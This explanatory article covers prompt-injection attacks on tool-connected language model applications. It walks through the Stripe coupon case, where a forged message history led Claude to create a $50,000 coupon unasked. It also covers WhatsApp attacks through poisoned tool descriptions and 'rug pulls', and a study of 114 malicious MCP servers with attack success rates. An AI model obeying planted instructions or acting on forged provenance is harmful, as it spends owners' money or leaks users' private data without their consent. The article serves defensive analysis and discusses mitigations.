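# Multi-component jailbreak attacks on language model applications with messaging, payment and other tool integrations

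## How tool-connected applications read text and act on it

In a multi-component jailbreak attack, hostile text enters a language model application through one component and causes harm through another. The components are the model, the channels that bring it text from outsiders, the tool integrations through which it reads from or acts on other services, and any filters, confirmation dialogs and memory stores around it. In the best-known case, a text message led Anthropic's assistant Claude to issue discount coupons in an account at the payment company Stripe. The weakness, which a single routine request can demonstrate, is in how the application carries text from the messaging service to the payment service, so the attack doesn't need a flaw in either service.

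### One request, from message to refund

A three-person shop that sells crockery online might use an AI assistant that can read customers' text messages, look up orders and issue refunds. The owner might ask it to deal with the overnight complaints.

1. Before the owner types anything, the application already holds a system prompt: standing instructions from the developer, for instance that only damaged goods qualify for a refund. Next to it stands a list of the available tools, with a description of each.
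2. The application joins the owner's request to that text and sends the whole to the model.
3. The model cannot open an inbox. It generates a tool call, a short structured passage that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here the call is for the new messages.
4. Ordinary software in the application picks out the tool call, fetches the messages and appends them to everything so far. This tool output now sits in the context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at one time, and the application sends the lot to the model again.
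5. The model generates another tool call, this time for a refund, with an order number and an amount.
6. The application may stop and show the owner a confirmation dialog. Whether it does depends on its settings, and an owner who has approved the refund tool once and for all will see nothing.
7. The application sends the refund request to the payment service under the shop's own credential. The service pays and returns a result, the application appends that too, and the model writes the owner a summary.

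The model never touches money. It produces text, and ordinary software turns some of that text into actions.

Suppose one of the overnight messages contains a complaint as well as a passage addressed to the assistant, asking for a refund on an order that arrived intact. If the model generates the matching tool call at step 5, the later steps run as usual. The credential is valid, and the refund request has an order number and an amount but no field for provenance (who wrote the text behind it and which channel it arrived through). A confirmation dialog helps only if the owner can tell this refund from the genuine ones in the same batch, and the dialog shows only an order number and an amount for each.

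### Why nothing in the sequence has authority

The owner's request, the shop's rule and the stranger's passage all reach the model in the same form. Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about this problem since 2022, writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything is glued together into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

Developers try to keep the parts distinct by wrapping each stretch of text in role tags, which label it as system prompt, user request, tool output and so on. They also train the model to rank the roles, giving system text priority over user text and treating tool output as information rather than as commands. But the tags are part of the sequence too, and no separate mechanism enforces the ranking, so the model follows it only as reliably as training has taught it to.

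In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether role tags govern how a model represents text internally. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on real conversations in which they had relabelled the users' text as tool output. If tags governed the representation, the classifier should have identified the text as tool output almost every time. Instead, across four models, it gave the user role a probability of 76 to 88 percent and the tool role at most 20 percent. The models represented text that read like a user's request as user text, even when it was labelled as tool output.

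The same team ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file while it summarised a web page. The planted command was the same each time, and only the text around it changed. The success rate was 2 percent when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70 percent when it registered most strongly. System prompts have a related weakness. Text registered as system text mainly when it was near the start of the sequence, and system tags further along made no difference. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and it is not known whether the largest commercial models have the same internal structure.

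Models do not obey every stranger, however. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, standard injections succeeded 0 to 2 percent of the time on every model except one small model, where they succeeded 26 percent of the time. They argue that models resist mostly by recognising familiar attacks, which does little against an unfamiliar one. A low success rate per attempt also gives limited protection when anyone with the shop's phone number can try again. One large public competition put the attack success rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, the most resistant model on its list, at 1.5 percent. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in a hundred would be 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78 percent. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the actual probability is, if anything, higher.

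Older technologies also mixed commands with data, and separating the two fixed the problem. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares LLMs to the telephone network when control signals travelled on the same line as the voice, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. A redesign in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries prevent this by treating the typed text as data, which the database engine never executes.

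Language models have no such slot, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A model computes the most likely next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that computation separates instructions from data. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. The shop's assistant fits this description because it has the owner's access to the payment account, while the texter has none. David C advises judging the risk by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

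### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Security writers use several overlapping names for attacks on language models. In a jailbreak, in the narrow sense, a user attacks the model's own safety training, typically to obtain content that the developer has forbidden. Prompt injection is an attack on an application, and it depends on the application joining trusted and untrusted text into one prompt. Willison (2024) insisted on this difference in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a page that reproduces his wording, includes his test that an attack is not prompt injection if the application has not joined the two kinds of text.

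Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the attacker types text into the application that overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the application and plants instructions in something it will later read. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction that a recruiter's screening software follows. The text message to the crockery shop is also indirect prompt injection.

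Distinguishing jailbreaking from prompt injection is useful because the victims differ. A user who coaxes a forbidden recipe out of a chatbot mostly harms the developer, whose policy has failed in public, while a stranger whose text message triggers a refund harms the shop owner, who did nothing unusual and may not notice for days. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for someone else.

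Yet people often call cases of this second kind jailbreaks. One reason is that the standard catalogues class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. According to the security firm Pillar Security, this is true of both the OWASP Top 10 for language model applications, a widely used list of security risks, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The term also appears in headlines. A Stripe engineer's slide in March 2026 listed the coupon case as "Claude Jailbroken to Mint Unlimited Stripe Coupons", according to a summary of the talk, *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta (Without Ruining Your Agents)* (2026).

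The term "multi-component jailbreak" uses "jailbreak" in a broad sense, to mean any input that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. One of those safeguards is the training that should stop a model from following instructions in tool output. The coupon case counts as a jailbreak in this sense because that safeguard failed, even though a coupon is not forbidden content.

### What each new connection adds

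The shop's assistant got its abilities through tool integrations, which much of the industry now builds on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. The MCP specification defines three parts. The host is the application that contains the model, a server offers tools or data from a service such as a payment account, and a client inside the host connects to a server. Clients and servers exchange messages in a common format, so the same server can work with any host that follows the standard.

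The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves largely open what may happen between two servers. In its design, the host controls interactions across servers and enforces the security boundaries. If the host puts the messaging server's output into the same context window from which the model calls the payment server, the two servers are connected, even though neither has code that refers to the other.

Willison objects to MCP because it encourages users to assemble such combinations themselves. By June 2025 he had collected dozens of reports of data theft through prompt injection in products from Microsoft, Google, Slack and others. The vendors had fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the route by which data left. A vendor can do that for its own product, but nobody does it for the set of servers that a shop owner has installed.

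The number of routes from outside text to sensitive actions grows faster than the number of connections. Suppose an assistant reads three channels that outsiders can write to: text messages, customers' checkout notes and product reviews. It also has four tools for sensitive actions, meaning tool calls with material consequences: issuing a refund, creating a coupon, canceling an order and sending an email. Text from any channel might influence the use of any tool, so there are up to 3 × 4 = 12 channel-tool pairs. With n channels and m sensitive tools, the maximum is n × m. A tester who has only tried using text messages to trigger refunds has examined one of the twelve pairs.

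Then the owner connects a calendar. It is a channel because outsiders can send invitations to it, and a sensitive tool because the assistant can delete appointments in it. The number of channel-tool pairs rises from 12 to 4 × 5 = 20, an increase of eight (n + m + 1 in general). In one of the new pairs, the calendar is both the channel and the tool. The other seven pair it with services that the owner installed earlier, perhaps after careful thought.

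These figures can be too high or too low. A channel and a tool form a pair only if they share a context window, so a shop that summarises its reviews in a separate session without tools removes four of the original twelve pairs. The count is too low if it leaves out tool descriptions, which also enter the context window and make a server from an untrustworthy source a channel even if it never fetches a message.

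### Which combinations are dangerous

Willison proposed a test for the risk of data theft, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An application with all three is vulnerable to exfiltration, the sending of private data to an attacker. Besides sending messages, an application can leak data by loading an image from a web address or by showing a link that the user clicks. Willison argues that only removing one of the three reliably prevents this class of attack, and that external communication is generally the easiest to remove.

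The trifecta leaves out attacks that steal nothing, as Willison acknowledged in a November 2025 entry of his series *Prompt injection*. He was reviewing Meta's proposed Agents Rule of Two, which says an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session unless a human supervises it: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Willison liked the rule but noticed that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change state as safe, even though it can do damage without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" was meant to cover any system that matters to the user's security, and Meta changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

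In a talk on 4 March 2026, Andrew Bullen, who leads AI security at Stripe, gave a two-part test for the missing case, in which untrusted content plus a sensitive action is enough for harm. He called this the "lethal bifecta" because it had no official name. An unsigned wiki entry, *Lethal Bifecta*, explains that it has one condition fewer than the trifecta because a thief has to read data and then send it, whereas a damaging action doesn't require the reading step. The entry also quotes Bullen's rule of thumb for what counts as sensitive: production writes (changes to live systems), broad communications, and sending a message. The name may not last, since the abstract of his next talk, *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta* (Bullen, 2026), covers data theft and human confirmation without using it. The idea is close to Meta's rule as Ayzenberg reads it, except that the word "sensitive" takes the place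 of Meta's second property.

Both tests describe what an attack needs but don't predict how often one will succeed. The crockery shop fails both. Order lookup gives the assistant customers' names and addresses, text messages bring in untrusted content, and the email tool can send data out, so a hostile text could make the assistant look up other people's orders and email them to an attacker. The text messages and the refund tool are enough to fail the two-part test. Refunds normally return to the card that paid, so the likely attacker is a customer with a real order, who doesn't need anyone's private data.

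Removing the email tool would close the obvious route for leaking the addresses but leave the refund exposed, and removing the refund, coupon and cancellation tools would still leave the addresses exposed. All four tools are sensitive by Bullen's rule of thumb, so the owner could require approval for each of them. A person would then have to approve the refund and the outgoing email, but the chat window could still load an image without approval.

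## The text message that made Claude issue Stripe coupons

General Analysis, a security firm, published the coupon demonstration on 16 July 2025. The attack follows the same path as the crockery shop's refund. A few weeks earlier, the firm had shown how to extract private tables through an integration for Supabase, a database service. Willison (2025) called that attack another lethal trifecta in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. The coupon attack stole no data, so Bullen's two-part test describes it better than the trifecta does.

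*Claude Metadata-Spoofing Attack*, an unsigned account on ai-era.pages.dev that follows the firm's post, names the researchers as Rez Havaei, Rex Liu and Maximilian Li. Perry Carpenter read parts of the post aloud in *It's a Personality Problem* (2025), an episode of the AI podcast The FAIK Files. The two accounts agree on the outline of the attack but leave some doubt about how the forgery worked and whether the application asked the owner for approval.

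### What the owner had connected

The firm created the scenario itself, running Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, with two integrations. The fictional business owner managed payments, coupons and credits through Stripe's official MCP integration. Anthropic's extension for iMessage, Apple's messaging service, fetched the texts sent to and from the business's phone number.

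The attacker had no account with the business, no password and no key. He could only text a number that the business gave to its customers. The owner had supplied a Stripe secret key, which authorises changes to the payment account, and had switched on the tool that creates coupons. Claude's calls to Stripe would use that key.

Anthropic's *Read and Send iMessages* (2026) lists four tools for the iMessage extension: one searches contacts, two read messages and one sends them. The extension is therefore both a channel and a sensitive tool. A hostile text would normally sit in the inbox until the owner asked for something like a summary of the morning's messages. macOS asks the user's permission before the extension can open Messages or Contacts, but that permission does not limit what Claude may do in Stripe after reading a message.

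### One refusal and one coupon

In a crude first attempt, the attacker sent what looked like a customer's thank-you note, with a request to Claude for a $50,000 coupon in the middle. Claude asked the owner to confirm the request and did not create the coupon, according to ai-era.pages.dev.

In the second attempt, the attacker again sent a single text message, but wrote it to look like a message history with seven invented turns, two from the customer and five from the owner. Each turn had a date, a sender and a marker of who had written it, in the same format the iMessage extension uses. In the invented history, the customer asked for the coupon, the owner agreed, and the owner then left a message telling Claude to create it. This time Claude called the Stripe tool and created a $50,000 coupon without asking anyone.

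According to the same account, the attacker knew which labels to copy because the extension's code was open source. Keeping the code secret probably wouldn't have helped much, since anyone with a Mac and Claude Desktop could install the extension and study its output.

A coupon is a discount on the business's own sales, so the attacker gains only if he buys something with it. Carpenter and his co-host Mason Amadeus therefore overstated the harm when they called the coupon free money on the podcast. The account by ai-era.pages.dev ends when the coupon is created. It doesn't report that Claude texted the code to the attacker, although Claude could have done so with the extension's sending tool, or that anyone redeemed it. The "unlimited" in the post's headline extrapolates from one coupon, which is reasonable if the message works repeatedly and nothing caps the amount.

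The two attempts show that a refusal of the plain request did not carry over to a disguised version of it. The second message added copied labels, a plausible business reason, an agreement by the owner and some repeated urging, so the attempts don't show which part of the disguise mattered. ai-era.pages.dev credits both the labels and the model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already agreed to. The firm could have separated these two mechanisms by sending the same story without labels, and then the labels around a bare request. Neither account reports such a test.

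The second mechanism is also doubtful on the account's own evidence. Carpenter, too, took the forged history to contain Claude's earlier consent, but the message reproduced on ai-era.pages.dev attributes the agreement to the owner. A model that acts on it is following what looks like an instruction from the person in charge, so consistency with its own earlier words may not be needed to explain its behavior.

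Neither account gives the number of tries, so the attack success rate is also unknown. Carpenter guessed that the researchers had rehearsed the conversation many times in a test environment before putting it into a message. If he was right, the published success is weak evidence of how often a first draft would work. The owner would still be at risk, because a real attacker can rehearse on his own copy of the same software.

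### A true label and several false ones

The exact failure is easy to misdescribe. For each message, the iMessage extension builds a small record with four fields and hands it to the model. Two of the fields, the sender and the marker of whether the owner wrote the message, state its provenance. The code excerpt in ai-era.pages.dev shows where each field comes from:

| Field | Where the extension gets it | Could the attacker choose its value? |
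| --- | --- | --- |
| Message text | The body of the text message | Yes, all of it |
| Date | The stored message record | Only by choosing when to send |
| Sender | The stored message record | Only by texting from another number |
| Written by the owner, yes or no | The stored message record | No |

The extension's code copies the sender and the owner marker from the stored record. The attack did not alter that record, which should have correctly shown the attacker's message as coming from outside. This contradicts the explanation in the summary above that excerpt, in which the extension takes both from the text of the message and an attacker could overwrite them by typing.

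The forgery was entirely inside the first field. Software had correctly labeled the whole message Claude received as a stranger's, but the stranger had typed five false labels into it that marked parts of it as the owner's. Claude then made a tool call consistent with the false labels.

An ordinary program that checks the owner marker gets the right answer. The model got it wrong because it reads all four fields as one run of text, in which a copied label looks much like a real one. The relabelling experiment by Ye and colleagues supports this explanation of Claude's behaviour but doesn't confirm it, since they ran it on other models. The cause matters for the repair. If the extension had read its labels out of the message body, every program that relied on those labels would have been wrong, but a programmer could have corrected the extension in an afternoon.

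The same extension had another flaw. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Claude Desktop extensions enabling remote code execution* reports that versions of the iMessage connector before 0.1.9 pasted incoming input straight into commands in AppleScript, Apple's scripting language. Text from a hostile web page could break out of its place in the command and run instructions on the user's computer. The consequences were serious because Claude Desktop extensions run with full system permissions, as Koi Security researchers explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*.

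Programmers conventionally fix that flaw by escaping the input, which means marking its special characters as plain text. AppleScript has fixed rules about where quoted text begins and ends, and escaping keeps the input within those limits, but the coupon attack didn't break any of these rules.

### Whether stricter formatting would help

ai-era.pages.dev nevertheless recommends a stricter format. Its main proposal is that the extension should enforce a firm boundary between its own labels and the message body, with the labels arriving by a verified side channel instead of coming from text that a user controls. But the code already takes the labels from the stored record. And while software can receive them separately, the model cannot.

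Programmers argued about this on Hacker News, a discussion site for the software industry. In the copy of the thread on the website frontpage, the commenter paxys compared the demonstration to leaving a website open to SQL injection and then declaring SQL broken. haileys replied that language models have no equivalent to the fix for SQL injection, and offered a small test as evidence.

The test used JSON, a common format for structured data in which quotation marks show where each value starts and stops. Haileys wrote a valid JSON object with a properly escaped message field, which included an instruction to use a different object instead. Any JSON parser would have returned the whole field as one harmless string. When haileys asked ChatGPT to extract the field, it returned the value planted in that text.

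A third commenter, firesteelrain, blamed the wording of the request and reported that more exact wording produced the right answer. Then runako tried that wording on several OpenAI models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini (at two settings) still returned the planted value. Only o3 did not, and runako estimated that it cost about twice as much as the models that failed.

These were informal trials on models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken, and copying the wrong value is a much smaller error than issuing a coupon. The trials don't measure how often escaped text would trigger a payment. They do refute the narrower claim that correct formatting is enough, because one good counterexample is sufficient to disprove a claim that general. The o3 result supports the same conclusion, since o3 received the same format as the other models and its resistance must have come from the model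 itself.

In another comment on frontpage, btown imagined a company that lets a model look up products for customers in an internal system. An attacker fills in the enquiry form with text that resembles the traffic between the model and its tools. The company's software escapes the text correctly, but the company still depends on the model to distinguish it from real traffic.

Strict formatting can still help the software around the model. Because the owner marker was accurate, a program in Claude Desktop could have used it to detect a stranger's text in the context window and held any coupon request until the owner approved it, without relying on the model's judgment. The trust labels that ai-era.pages.dev proposes for every channel throughout the context window would help in the same way if software enforced them. If only the model reads them, an attacker can imitate them too.

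The owner could also block messages from strangers. Anthropic's *iMessage* describes a later plugin for the coding tool Claude Code that accepts messages only from contacts on a list the user controls. This isn't much use to a shop that wants to hear from new customers.

### Whether the application asked for approval

In this case, "confirmation" can mean either the question Claude generated in the first attempt, asking the owner to confirm the coupon, or the dialog Claude Desktop can show before it runs a tool call. The two look similar to the owner but fail in different ways.

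The model generates its question from whatever is in the context window, so a forged history that already contains the owner's consent can make the question seem unnecessary. This evidently happened in the second attempt. The application shows the dialog according to a setting for that tool, regardless of what any message says. ai-era.pages.dev doesn't distinguish between the two when it concludes that forged history can bypass human confirmation. That conclusion holds for the model's question but doesn't follow for the dialog.

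Two accounts suggest that the confirmation dialog was not switched on. The user rhavaeis, presumably Rez Havaei, claimed in *Security Exploit Uses Claude's iMessage Integration to Generate Unlimited Stripe Coupons* that an attacker could invoke any tool "without alerting the user". ai-era.pages.dev likewise reports that no confirmation prompt appeared and that the call to Stripe was visible only as a log entry, which the owner would miss unless he was watching.

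The post's own advice suggests why. According to The FAIK Files, the firm told readers never to enable automatic confirmation on high-risk tools. In the discussion on frontpage, the commenter wunderwuzzi23 quoted the same warning and pointed out that this protection was on by default, but that the post mentioned it only at the very end. Approval is also configurable according to Anthropic's current documentation, and administrators of Claude Desktop can lock each tool to "allow", "ask" or "blocked".

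None of these sources records which setting the firm used. Most likely, the coupon tool had automatic approval. That would reconcile the warning with the tool call running without a dialog, and the setting, rather than the forged message, would explain why no dialog appeared. It is also possible that a dialog appeared, the researchers clicked through it, and the later retelling omitted this. Either way, the demonstration gives no evidence that forged text can bypass an enabled dialog.

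An approval dialog would probably have worked well against this attack, because a request for a $50,000 coupon that the owner never agreed to is much easier to spot than a single bad refund in a batch. Keeping the dialog on is harder, since people tire of clicking "approve", as wunderwuzzi23 noted. But Claude Desktop's settings apply to each tool separately, so an owner could let Claude read messages freely and still require approval for coupons.

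### The argument over realism

Many of the programmers who read the post objected to the set-up more than to the attack. In the thread on frontpage, a commenter called Aurornis stressed that General Analysis, which sells protection against such attacks, had built the set-up it broke into rather than finding it at a business. Aurornis conceded that someone who didn't know better might connect Stripe and iMessage to Claude Desktop with full permissions, but denied that a real production system looks like that. Another commenter, paxys, thought it absurd to let a model issue coupons of any value and said the remedy was simply not to do it.

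Yet an owner who copied the example configuration in Stripe's own instructions would have given Claude about as much access as the firm did. Before the demonstration, Stripe's installation page for the integration showed a Claude Desktop configuration that enabled all the tools, including one for creating coupons, and used a secret key. The iMessage extension was also an official product, made by Anthropic.

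Stripe's example weakens the criticism that the setup was absurd, because it shows that an owner could easily arrive at those permissions. It doesn't show how many owners did, or how many of those also let Claude read texts from customers. One commenter on the thread suggested that an owner might want both so that a support assistant could check a customer's payment and issue a coupon for the inconvenience. Another replied that such an assistant should have a spending limit and someone to refer larger requests to, as a new member of staff would. By then the two commenters had more or less accepted that the assistant would have some power and were disagreeing about how much.

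In reply to Aurornis, Rhavaeis argued that it did not matter whether people connect both Stripe and iMessage, because once a user connects iMessage, an attacker can call any other tool connected to the same application, such as Gmail or a calendar. The coupon only illustrated Claude's inability to tell fabricated messages from real ones.

He was right about the structure, since the attack exploited no fault in Stripe and the forged history would have had the same form if it had asked Claude to delete an appointment. A separate demonstration from the same month supports him. *Code Execution Through Email* (Security Boulevard, 2025) describes connecting Claude Desktop to a Gmail server and to a shell server, which runs commands on the computer. An email then led Claude to execute code. The channel and the tool were both different from those in the Stripe attack, and the article again found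 no fault in any single component. rhavaeis said no when asked on Hacker News whether the same people were behind both demonstrations.

However, the reply overgeneralizes from some tools to any tool. Two staged attacks on one application show that the weakness isn't limited to Stripe. But a message can make Claude delete a calendar or forward an inbox only if the model generates that particular call and no approval dialog blocks it, so each action would need its own test. Nor did rhavaeis answer Aurornis's question about frequency. Even a general weakness can harm few people if few of them combine an open channel with a powerful tool and turn off the approvals.

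Stripe has since changed how owners grant those powers. A later version of the package ties the available tools to a restricted key, whose permissions the owner picks individually. Stripe's current instructions, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, offer a choice between agent keys and OAuth, a sign-in standard that gives an application its own access without handing over the main key. The connector's entry in Claude's directory, Anthropic's *Stripe*, no longer lists a separate tool for coupons but does list a general one for writing to the Stripe account. Claude can presumably issue a coupon through that tool only if the connection's permissions allow it. An owner who grants write access to coupons, lets Claude read strangers' texts and sets the tool to automatic approval would be relying on the model alone to refuse.

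## WhatsApp messages and a malicious second tool server

The coupon attack arrived in a customer's message, but outside text can also enter the context window through a tool's description. In April 2025, three months before the coupon demonstration, the security firm Invariant Labs tried both routes on an assistant connected to WhatsApp. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer describe the two experiments in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025).

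### A tool that nobody called

In the first experiment, the user had connected two MCP servers to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. A trustworthy WhatsApp server let the assistant list chats, check for new messages and send replies. The other server belonged to the attacker and offered one harmless-looking tool, which returned a fact of the day.

The fact tool's description contained false instructions about how to use the WhatsApp server's sending tool. When the user asked the assistant to send somebody a message, the assistant sent it to the attacker's number with data from the user's chats attached. The assistant never called the fact tool, and the attacker's server never contacted the WhatsApp server. The data went out from the user's own WhatsApp account. Encryption did not protect the data because the assistant reads messages after WhatsApp has decrypted them.

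Invariant Labs claims that it could extract the user's entire chat history "when in context". The attacker got only what the assistant had already fetched, because the planted instructions applied to the output of an earlier request to list the chats.

The post doesn't name the model or give the number of attempts, so the attack success rate is unknown. A second security firm, Trail of Bits, supports the basic finding, also without figures. Its *Jumping the line* (2025) reports that the applications and models the firm tested, including Claude Desktop, followed a planted description that changed how they ran commands on the user's computer.

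The attacker first has to get the user to install the hostile server. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) tried one way of doing this, submitting a malicious server to three public directories of MCP servers, and concluded that the directories' checks were too lax to keep such servers out.

### How one description changes the use of another tool

The influence of the fact tool on the WhatsApp tool follows from the way an application prepares the model's input.

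1. On connecting to a server, the application asks for a list of its tools. The server returns each tool's name, its description and the arguments it takes.
2. The application puts the descriptions from all servers into the same context window, before the model has called any tool.
3. The user asks the assistant to send a message to a friend. The model has to generate a call with a recipient and a text, and it computes both from everything in the window, including the fact tool's description.
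4. If the model follows the planted instructions, the call names the genuine WhatsApp tool but contains the attacker's number.
5. The application passes the call to the WhatsApp server, which receives a well-formed request from an authorised application and sends the message.

MCP attaches each description to one tool but does not limit the text to that tool. A legitimate description may need to mention other tools. For example, a calendar server might advise finding a free slot with one tool before booking with another. An application that rejected every such reference would also reject some useful servers.

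Invariant Labs calls this kind of interference "shadowing". Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published six days earlier, showed the same effect with email. The trusted email server worked as designed, but the description of a calculator tool made Cursor's assistant send all emails to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

A common precaution with untrusted software is to run it in a sandbox, which limits its access to files and the network. Whether this helps depends on which component sends out the private data. In an example by Willison, a poisoned calculator tool gets the model to hand over a private file, and the tool's own code then sends the file to an outside server. A sandbox without network access would block that last step. Sandboxing the hostile server would not stop the WhatsApp attack, because that server only has to supply a description, which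 any working server must be able to do, and the trusted server sends the data.

MCP's separation of servers does not help either because, as Trail of Bits points out, the model itself carries the instructions between them.

### Approval before the change

Cursor asked for confirmation before the message went out, but its dialog did not make the harm visible. Some MCP clients also give the user an earlier chance to stop the attack by showing a tool's description at installation and asking for approval. In the first experiment, however, the attacker's server supplied an innocent description on its first launch and switched to the hostile one on its second. Invariant Labs calls this change a rug pull.

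The user had approved a particular tool description, but the application treated the approval as permission for the tool itself. Servers resend their tool descriptions when they reconnect, and the clients did not notify users of changes. From the second launch on, the model therefore read instructions that the user had never seen.

Invariant Labs recommends pinning, in which the application stores a hash of the approved tool description and compares it with the hash of the current one. A hash is a short value computed from a text, and in practice any edit to the text changes it. Trail of Bits advises alerting users or administrators whenever a new tool appears or a tool's description changes.

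An application can pin the description, the version of the server's software, or both, and each catches different changes. In the WhatsApp experiment, the same code produced both of the sleeper's descriptions, so pinning the version alone would not have stopped it, but comparing the descriptions would have caught it.

The reverse applies to postmark-mcp, a real server for sending email. According to the vendor PolicyLayer, version 1.0.16, dated 17 September 2025, secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside address. The change was in the code, so a hash of the description would not have revealed it unless the author had also edited the description. Pinning the software version would have prevented automatic upgrades from earlier releases to this one.

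Pinning does not help if a description was already malicious when the user approved it. It also does not protect against malicious text in tool outputs, which are supposed to change from one call to the next.

### One message and no second server

Invariant Labs added the second experiment to its post on 9 April. This time the user had connected only the trusted WhatsApp server, and the attacker, who knew the user's number, sent the user a single WhatsApp message. When the assistant in Cursor listed the chats, the tool output included this message, and the instructions in it again redirected the next message the user sent. The attacker obtained the numbers of the user's recent WhatsApp contacts but not the chat history.

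The text that worked requested only contacts, so the smaller amount of data stolen doesn't show that messages give an attacker less access than descriptions do. The text from the first experiment, which requested the chats, failed when the researchers tried it as a message, and they don't report trying an adapted version.

The attack did not require a second server because the WhatsApp server alone meets all three conditions of Willison's trifecta: it holds private data, brings in text from strangers and can send messages out. A user who vets every server before installing it can still be attacked by anyone who has their phone number.

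*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that 92.3 percent of the MCP tools it examined did nothing to sanitise outside data before passing it to the model. It recommends that a tool return only an identifier, a count or a status when the task needs nothing more. A WhatsApp server could, for example, list chats without any message text, which would keep a stranger's words out of the context window until the user asked for that chat. The risk would return when the assistant opened the chat, and a messaging assistant has to read messages to be of much use.

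### Whether tool outputs carry less weight

The text from the first experiment did not work when the researchers sent it as a message. They had to make it resemble the surrounding chat data, a forgery much like the one in the coupon case. Even then, they found this attack slightly harder than the one through the tool description. Invariant Labs suggests this may be because training teaches models to give tool outputs less authority than tool descriptions, or because outputs are less prominent in the context window.

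One text that failed in a new place is weak evidence for either reason, since it may have suited a tool description better than a chat list. *MCP-ITP* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which injection methods designed for tool outputs lose most of their success when researchers put the same instructions into tool descriptions. If descriptions always carried more weight, the move should have helped. Both failures make sense if hostile text works best in the place it was written for.

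A proper test would change only the location of the planted text and keep the model, the application, the user's request and the harmful action the same. Researchers would have to adapt the text to each location with equal care and run each version many times. They would also have to vary how prominent the text is, for example by adding more or less text after it. If planted text still worked better in tool descriptions than elsewhere at equal prominence, the more likely cause would be that the model learned in training to give those descriptions more authority.

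Comparing existing benchmarks would not show whether an attack's location affects the results. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, notes that earlier benchmarks placed their attacks in tool outputs. Any difference between its results and theirs could come from the tasks, the models or the attacks themselves rather than the location.

### What happened with 114 malicious servers

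In a larger study, *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai built 114 malicious MCP servers. They use "component" to mean a part of a single server, such as its tool descriptions, its code, the responses its tools return or the configuration file that starts it.

The team identified 16 distinct routes by which hostile content in these parts could lead to a harmful action, allowing at most two tools and two rounds of model output. It added two near-duplicates as a check and one route through the configuration file, making 19. For each route it built six servers, one per goal: stealing data, opening remote access, downloading and running a program, encrypting files for ransom, sabotage, and installing a backdoor.

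The researchers tested the servers in two host applications, Cursor and Claude Desktop. They used five models in Cursor and the two Claude Sonnet models in Claude Desktop, the only models available there. In each run, they typed an ordinary request, such as booking a flight, and did not intervene again, so the results don't measure any protection an attentive user might provide. They ran every server five times in each setting, so each percentage below comes from 30 runs.

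The table compares four of the routes. In two, planted text leads the model to misuse a tool built into the host application, such as the one that runs commands. In the other two, the text leads the model to pass a particular argument to a second tool on the malicious server, and that tool's code then does the harm.

| Application and model | Description, then built-in tool | Response, then built-in tool | Description, then second tool's code | Response, then second tool's code |
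| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor, Gemini 3.0 | 56.7% | 53.3% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Cursor, DeepSeek 3.1 | 56.7% | 63.3% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| Cursor, GPT-5 | 40.0% | 3.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Cursor, Sonnet 4.0 | 66.7% | 60.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Cursor, Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 96.7% |
| Claude Desktop, Sonnet 4.0 | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 13.3% |
| Claude Desktop, Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |

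The built-in tool columns give Invariant Labs' hypothesis some support. In Cursor, planted descriptions succeeded more often than planted responses on four of the five models. The difference is large for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, but only one or two runs out of 30 for Gemini 3.0 and Sonnet 4.0. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model has to rely on descriptions to learn what its tools do, but can examine responses as data from outside.

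The order mostly reverses in the other two columns, where that explanation should also apply. In Cursor, responses did better than descriptions on three models and equally well on a fourth. Claude Desktop with Sonnet 4.0 is an exception, with 83.3 percent for descriptions and 13.3 percent for responses. The team also chose whichever attack technique it expected to work best on each route, so the wording changed along with the location. The results show that outputs don't always carry less weight, but leave open whether they do when everything else is equal.

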